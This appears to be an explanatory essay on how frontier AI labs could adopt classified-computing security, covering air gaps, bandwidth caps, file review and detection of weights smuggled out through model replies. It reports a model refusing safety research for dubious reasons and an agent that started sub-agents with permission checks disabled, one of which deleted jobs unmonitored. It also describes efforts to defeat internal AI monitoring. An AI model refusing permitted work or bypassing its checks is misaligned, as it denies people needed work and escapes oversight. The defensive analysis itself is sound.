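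A spill can happen without anyone breaking through the boundary, for example when an employee writes something secret on the wrong computer. In September 2025 the Energy Department told one of NNSA's contractors that it would investigate the processing of classified information on unapproved systems at a laboratory in Santa Barbara (Department of Energy's *Notice of Intent to Investigate, Mission Support and Test Services, LLC* (2025)). An AI lab can avoid this kind of spill with model weights by starting the training run on an isolated machine. Spills of research ideas would be much harder to avoid, because ideas often begin in a chat message or a notebook before anyone has decided that they need protecting.

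## Which practices frontier AI labs could adopt

A frontier AI lab could copy several practices from classified computing fairly cheaply, starting with a local mirror of public software and a hard limit on how much data can leave the machines that hold its model weights. Having people read every outgoing file would cost far more. Complete isolation is possible for a model that only the lab's staff use, but it conflicts with selling access to the public.

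### RAND's five security levels

RAND grades a lab's security by the strongest attacker it could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers the lab could probably stop | How the lab holds its weights | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Basic precautions | |
| 2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | All copies on a few monitored systems | |
| 3 | Criminal gangs, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Dedicated devices, with software that lets staff use a model but makes copying it harder | 2 |
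| 4 | Most routine operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, with hardware that limits how fast data can leave | 4 |
| 5 | Most of the few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities | A completely isolated network, except for copies that serve customers | 8 |

Isolation begins at security level 4 and is almost total at level 5, where even people with approved access should be unable to take large amounts of data out of the room. Staff may not connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to fix a critical fault. In a 2024 report, RAND judged that nobody could yet reach level 5 and that labs would probably need the government's help. In the Institute for Progress's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, the report's lead author, Sella Nevo, has since proposed a national effort to reach it.

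RAND's experts largely agreed on the first two levels but not on the top two. Some thought level 3 would stop every attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. Some wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, which others considered unnecessary or unworkable. The experts also debated heatedly whether to limit output rates. Supporters thought the limits would be very effective and barely affect legitimate work, while opponents thought they would fail and severely harm that work.

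Anthropic has used limits of this kind since 2025, so a large commercial service can operate with at least a loose limit. It might not be able to operate with one tight enough to stop a patient state attacker.

### The SL5 Task Force's draft standard

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project founded in March 2025, is trying to turn RAND's top security level into detailed requirements. It wants labs to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. The first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), came out in March. Its threat model is an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, but this doesn't mean either company endorses the draft.

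The design places "weight enclaves" inside a larger air-gapped network. Researchers work on the outer network, which can cover several sites. Each enclave is in a single building and contains the machines that train, run and examine the most capable models. Only tested and digitally signed code can run in an enclave, and nobody may program there interactively. Hardware limits how fast data can leave, so a thief who defeated every other safeguard would still need an impractically long time to steal the weights.

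For example, if a model's weights take up 2 terabytes (TB) and an enclave can send out 2 gigabytes (GB) a day, copying them out takes 1,000 days. A thief might reduce the precision of the weights to make a usable copy a quarter of the size, which would take 250 days to send out. The lab therefore has to base its daily limit on the smallest copy worth stealing.

The cap makes it hard to train one model across several data centres. Enclaves cannot connect to each other over a network, so anything too large for the cap has to travel on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues admit that distributed training may be infeasible under this rule. As a speculative alternative, they suggest carrying updates between sites once a day.

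The rules for staff would also be expensive to follow. Every computer on the outer network must be in a hardened room without wireless devices, cameras or video calls. Only people with the highest of five levels of vetting may enter without an escort, and two of them must be present at all times. If a lab with 500 researchers applied these rules literally, it would have to vet almost all of them to the highest level or employ many escorts.

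### The argument over air-gapped training clusters

In his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made a prominent case for isolating training clusters. He expected AI to automate AI research within a few years, after which a country that stole the weights could run the same automated researchers and quickly catch up. He called for air-gapped data centres with the physical security of military bases, and for extensively vetted researchers to work in secure rooms. He argued that labs had to start at once because large clusters take years to plan.

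Aschenbrenner also answered the objection that security slows research. He argued that a lab that accepts a 10 per cent slowdown alone may fall behind its rivals. If every American lab accepts it, the country still does research at 90 per cent of its previous pace and no longer loses the results to theft. This is persuasive if isolation slows research by about 10 per cent and prevents most theft, but nobody has published a measurement of either.

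The strongest objection is still that isolating a network may take too long. In May 2026 Anthropic said its early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, when powerful AI might arrive. Isolation is of little use if a lab completes it after training the model it most needs to protect.

A lab that admitted only US citizens, or made everyone work in windowless rooms, would also lose recruits to labs without those rules. Thiergart and colleagues have not settled how to vet foreign staff, and they note that privacy laws in California and Illinois may limit how closely a company can monitor employees.

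Isolation also makes it harder for outsiders to find a model's faults. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes refused, for dubious reasons, to help with safety research, which Anthropic admitted it had missed. An isolated lab could still invite testers in, but far fewer people would examine each model.

An air gap would also do less for Aschenbrenner's other concern, the theft of research methods, which people can carry out in their heads.

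Isolation makes the most sense for a model that a lab uses mainly for its own research. If the lab copies the model to several commercial clouds a few weeks after training, isolating the training cluster protects the weights only until then.

### What the labs do now

Of the three leading labs, Anthropic has published the most detail about its security. In May 2025 it said it had more than 100 controls for protecting weights, including early limits on outbound bandwidth. Model weights are so large that copying them out creates unusual traffic, which security systems can detect and block. Anthropic planned to tighten the limits until even a thief who had broken into much of its network would find it very hard to copy out the weights before someone noticed.

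In February 2026 Anthropic listed its ten most notable controls. Besides the bandwidth limits, a second employee must approve access to weights, only approved software can run on employees' devices, and users of privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour. Anthropic excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the threats these controls should stop. It defined them as anyone who has lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access, which at the NSA would have included an administrator like Snowden.

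Anthropic listed the same ten controls in August, according to a security blog's review, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company redacted its caveats about six of them without identifying which six, so outsiders cannot tell how well the controls work. It also gave three reasons to expect theft to become harder to prevent: it keeps adding computers from providers whose security varies, AI improves attackers' abilities faster than defences mature, and stealing the weights becomes more attractive as the company closes off legitimate ways to copy a model's abilities.

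By October Anthropic had built a small prototype of its main research systems under extreme security and was running workloads in it to measure how much the security reduced productivity. It had done little on physical security and had published no results. Anthropic also planned to move some of the systems that run finished models into isolated environments "in the near future". This plan is more concrete than its doubts in May suggested, but falls far short of an isolated research network.

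OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published safety policies that cover the protection of weights. Both are among the 12 companies compared in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Google DeepMind's policy recommends level 4 on RAND's scale for a model that could fully automate AI research, but a recommendation doesn't show what the company has built. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that OpenAI kept some of its technology on offline computers and blocked unapproved outgoing internet connections.

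*Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier companies at roughly level 3. But in May 2025, a Task Force leader said in a talk, *Security*, that researchers' laptops sometimes still held model weights. Even level 2 requires labs to keep all copies of the weights on a few controlled systems, so some labs still had basic work to do. Limiting a data centre's outbound traffic does not protect a copy on a laptop.

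### A mirror and an easy way in

The easiest practice to adopt is running a package mirror like Livermore's, which needs only a server, some storage and an update schedule. It is useful even without an air gap, because a lab can point its existing cluster at the mirror and block other outside addresses.

Livermore's schedule of daily mirror updates would probably be too slow for researchers who change their code every hour. Hourly updates would be easy, but they would also bring in malicious releases before anyone noticed they were malicious. Since few experiments depend on a package released that morning, a lab could copy established versions immediately and hold new ones for a few days, except for urgent security fixes.

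Thiergart and colleagues would be much stricter. They would keep all outside data, including training text, images and prompts, in a separate staging area until software had screened it for attempts to corrupt or manipulate a model. People would then review at least a sample of what the software flagged. They concede that no available detector is good enough against a sophisticated attacker. Screening is still worthwhile against crude attacks, but it is too weak to justify long delays.

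A lab that fears sabotage as much as theft has more reason to accept such delays than one that mainly wants to prevent the theft of its weights.

### What it would cost to read every outgoing file

At Livermore, two people read each file before it leaves the classified side. The example below uses assumed numbers to show what the same rule would require at an AI lab.

Suppose 500 researchers each send out 10 files a day, and two reviewers each spend 5 minutes on every file. That makes 5,000 files a day and 50,000 minutes of reading, or about 833 hours. If reviewers work eight-hour days, the lab needs about 104 of them full-time, roughly one for every five researchers. Holidays, illness and training would raise the number to about 123, using the working hours assumed earlier for round-the-clock staffing.

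Paying 104 reviewers $105,200 each, the lowest salary in Amazon's notice for its classified regions, would cost $10.9 million a year before benefits. A lab that spends billions on computing could afford this. Recruiting them would be harder, because a reviewer has to understand AI research well enough to recognise a valuable idea in someone else's code, and most people who can do that would probably rather do research. Researchers would also have to wait for reviewers to check each file.

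Sending out fewer files would do the most to reduce the number of reviewers the lab needs. At one file a day per researcher, it would need only about 10. The lab could reach that rate by putting email, documents and the shared code store inside the boundary, so that files leave only for publication or for outside partners. Thiergart and colleagues' outer network would allow this, but researchers would have to do most of their work inside it.

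AI also gives reviewers more code to read. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each produced about eight times as many lines of code a day as before, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. Anthropic cautions that this overstates the productivity gain, but a reviewer would have to read every line, useful or not.

### Size limits, automatic checks and sampling

A lab could exempt most outgoing files from human review by setting a size limit. Suppose each of 500 researchers can send out 10 text files a day, of up to 100 kilobytes each, without review. A thief who controlled all of their allowances could remove 500 megabytes a day and would need about 11 years to copy 2 terabytes of weights. A version a quarter of the size would still take almost three years, by which time the model would be badly out of date. But 100 kilobytes is enough for about 2,000 lines of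 code, which could include the core of a new training method, so the exemption would give up most of the protection for know-how.

Automatic checks could recover some of it. Software can reject binary files and text that looks like encoded data, and a language model can search the rest for descriptions of secret methods. The model would make mistakes, and a dishonest employee could keep rewording a document until it passed.

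For servers that answer customers, *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends matching every outgoing message to an incoming request. This stops a compromised server from sending out unrequested data, though an accomplice could pose as a customer and collect the replies.

A language model's replies could contain stolen data without looking suspicious. The model usually has several suitable next words and chooses among them partly at random. Malicious software could control those choices to encode pieces of the weights. A trusted computer can check for this by rerunning the request with the same random numbers and comparing the results. Harmless differences between processors can also change a word, so the lab has to judge many replies together.

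*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) describes a test for detecting attempts to smuggle out a model's weights through its replies. A lab can check the test after every reply, for as long as it likes, and the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a level chosen in advance. In trials on four models, the test quickly caught every simulated attacker who did not know the random numbers. Some attackers who did know them avoided detection for 250 replies by sending only a few hundredths of a bit per token.

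At 0.03 bits per token, a billion tokens would carry less than 4 megabytes, so stealing the weights this way would be very slow. But a 256-bit encryption key would need only about 8,500 tokens, or a few long answers. The test protects weights much better than small secrets, so the lab should keep its keys and passwords off the machines that answer customers.

Sampling saves the most staff time. Reading a random 5 per cent of the files would take about five reviewers instead of 104. If a thief split the weights into 100 files, reviewers would have a 99 per cent chance of opening at least one. But if someone sent out a single page about a training method, there would be a 95 per cent chance that no reviewer would read it. If reviewers read the sample only after the files have left, they can identify a thief but cannot get the data back.

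Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI systems shows the danger of sampling too little. The company checks 0.2 per cent of one category of internal traffic. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the cyber incidents that led to the company's higher rating for the risk of misbehaving models all occurred in that category.

A lab could combine these methods by blocking binary files, capping each person's daily total and checking everything else automatically. Reviewers would read the files the software flagged and a random sample of the others. If the software flagged 1 per cent of files and the lab sampled another 5 per cent, about six reviewers would be enough. This would protect the weights almost as well as having reviewers read every file, but an insider could still send out a short description of a method.

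### A connected twin for testing

An unclassified twin, like the one Livermore has for El Capitan, would be cheap for AI labs because they already train small models to test ideas before a large run. It would be less useful for safety research, because some abilities and faults appear only in the largest models, which researchers would still have to study inside the boundary.

A twin can also show how much isolation would slow a team's work. Before changing anything on its main cluster, a lab could disconnect the twin from the internet, ask one team to work there for a month and count the delays. Anthropic had a similar aim for its prototype. Its *Previous goals* describes the initial idea as a very small "mock secure research environment", with isolated networks and a few limited remote connections.

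### Keeping developers away from the weights

If a lab's software developers cannot log in to the machines that hold the model weights, a hacker who takes over a developer's laptop will find it much harder to reach the weights. In February 2026 Anthropic considered a trial in which all its staff would use models only through an API, even for research and training, but it chose two other projects first.

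Researchers who study how models work internally would lose the most. They often need to read and change the numbers inside a model while it runs, then decide what to try next. Under Thiergart and colleagues' rules for enclaves, they would have to write, test and sign a program for each new question.

AI agents blur the distinction because the same agent can write software and operate it. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes how an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a very sensitive cluster. Following outdated instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted many jobs. The company's monitoring covered none of these agents, and staff found out only because the jobs were missing. Anthropic believes the deletion was a mistake but has no record to confirm this.

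A lab should give agents the same restricted accounts it gives developers and prevent them from starting other agents with more access than their own. These limits take little effort and would be useful with or without an air gap.

### Isolating the cluster last

Setting up a cluster before isolating it, as Livermore did with El Capitan, also suits AI labs, but they would need to move faster. El Capitan took about six months to reach regular production after its move. If a $10 billion cluster loses its value evenly over five years, six months of idleness costs $1 billion. A lab could shorten the interruption by rehearsing the move on a twin and preparing its mirror, accounts and monitoring beforehand.

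The SL5 Task Force's plan for labs to reach level 5 within six months of deciding to do so relies on a similar approach. The lab has to build the walls, shielding and secure chips into the data centre years earlier, while it can still operate with an internet connection. Suitable chips may be the hardest part. Thiergart and colleagues point out that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on the host computer's processor for some of their protection, and that chip makers do not promise that their chips will resist physical attack.

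An attacker could also have hidden malware in the cluster while it was connected. Before loading valuable weights, the lab should erase the machines and verify their firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls each device.

### Accreditation without the government

A lab could copy accreditation by having a named person accept the remaining risk before the lab loads its weights. Thiergart and colleagues would let a company's chief security officer or site manager certify its secure rooms, but they list the value of this self-certification as an open question. It is probably worth little without an independent assessment, which US intelligence agencies require, because the person who signs works for executives who want the cluster running.

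An AI lab could approve the boundary, including the outbound limit, the accounts and the process for signing code, and reassess it only when one of those changed. Researchers could then change their experiments freely inside it. The lab could not wait months for a new approval, as Microsoft did for GPT-4, each time its research code changed.

### What is easier for an AI lab, and what is harder

An AI lab's big advantage over Livermore is that its coding agents can use its own best model inside the boundary. In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much they produced with its Mythos Preview model compared with what they would produce without AI. Anthropic reports a median answer of about four times as much. People may overestimate such gains, but even a much smaller gain would make a good internal model essential on an isolated network.

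Anthropic already uses a small version of this arrangement. In August 2026, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* set a default rule that tests of a model's hacking ability should run in a sandbox that has no internet access and can connect only to the model being tested.

AI labs' greatest disadvantage is that they serve the public. In February Anthropic offered Claude Opus 4.6 through its own service and through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. Each service needs a working copy of the model, so an attacker can choose the least protected one, and a lab's own air gap doesn't protect copies in other companies' data centres. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* points out that Anthropic had promised protection against corporate espionage, which would include spying by those cloud companies. The criticism concerns an earlier version of Anthropic's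 policy and is not evidence of theft, but it identifies a real difficulty.

AI labs also employ many foreign nationals, but a citizenship rule would not have stopped Manning, Snowden or Teixeira, who were all Americans. A lab would do better to vet people according to what they can access. Thiergart and colleagues base their five levels of vetting on this principle, but doubt that a private company can investigate people thoroughly enough to stop an operation that a state makes a top priority.

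The law also helps AI labs less than it helps the government. Stealing trade secrets is a federal crime, but prosecutors have to prove that the information was a trade secret and that the defendant meant to take it. By contrast, people who handle national defence information can face charges for gross negligence. A lab can dismiss or sue a careless employee, but it has to rely more on preventing leaks than on deterring them.

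### Models kept for internal use

Axios reported in November 2026 that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. Doing so would remove the main obstacle to isolation, because the lab would not need to serve the public or send copies to cloud partners. Thiergart and colleagues designed their standard mainly for a lab close to automating AI research, where they expect a model's value to come increasingly from internal work.

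Even then, an outbound limit might be hard to set. Automated research makes the limit more necessary, but it could also increase legitimate traffic so much that the limit provides far less protection. Suppose 500 researchers each use a million tokens of output a day, at about 4 bytes per token. That output totals 2 GB a day, and copying 2 TB of weights at that rate would take 1,000 days. If AI agents raise the average to 100 million tokens per researcher, the limit has to rise to 200 GB a day, and a thief could copy the weights in 10 days.

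Thiergart and colleagues suggest processing more of the output inside the enclave. For example, the model's written reasoning could stay there while only its final answers went out to researchers. This would save a great deal of bandwidth, but the lab would have to put its monitoring inside the enclave or lose a useful way to notice a model misbehaving.

A lab might also become careless with a model it never released. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and fewer outsiders would be able to test it. The lab would also have less revenue to pay for the isolation.

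### Evaluators with staff-like access

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees, so outsiders can examine a model before it is publicly released, or even if it never is. OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations the following month. Anthropic planned to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support this kind of access and protect evaluators' independence.

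Evaluators add to the number of insiders, but six people make little difference at a lab with hundreds of researchers. Most evaluators could work through an interface that doesn't let them copy the weights. They could provide the independent assessment that self-certification lacks. A METR employee spent three weeks in early 2026 trying to defeat Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. Anthropic has fixed some of them.

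Getting evaluators' findings out is harder, because a lab that reviews every document crossing the boundary could use the review to remove criticism. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. A lab with an air gap would need a similar rule that lets its reviewers remove technical secrets but not unwelcome conclusions. If the lab and the evaluators disagreed, a person they had chosen together could read the disputed passage inside the boundary and decide.
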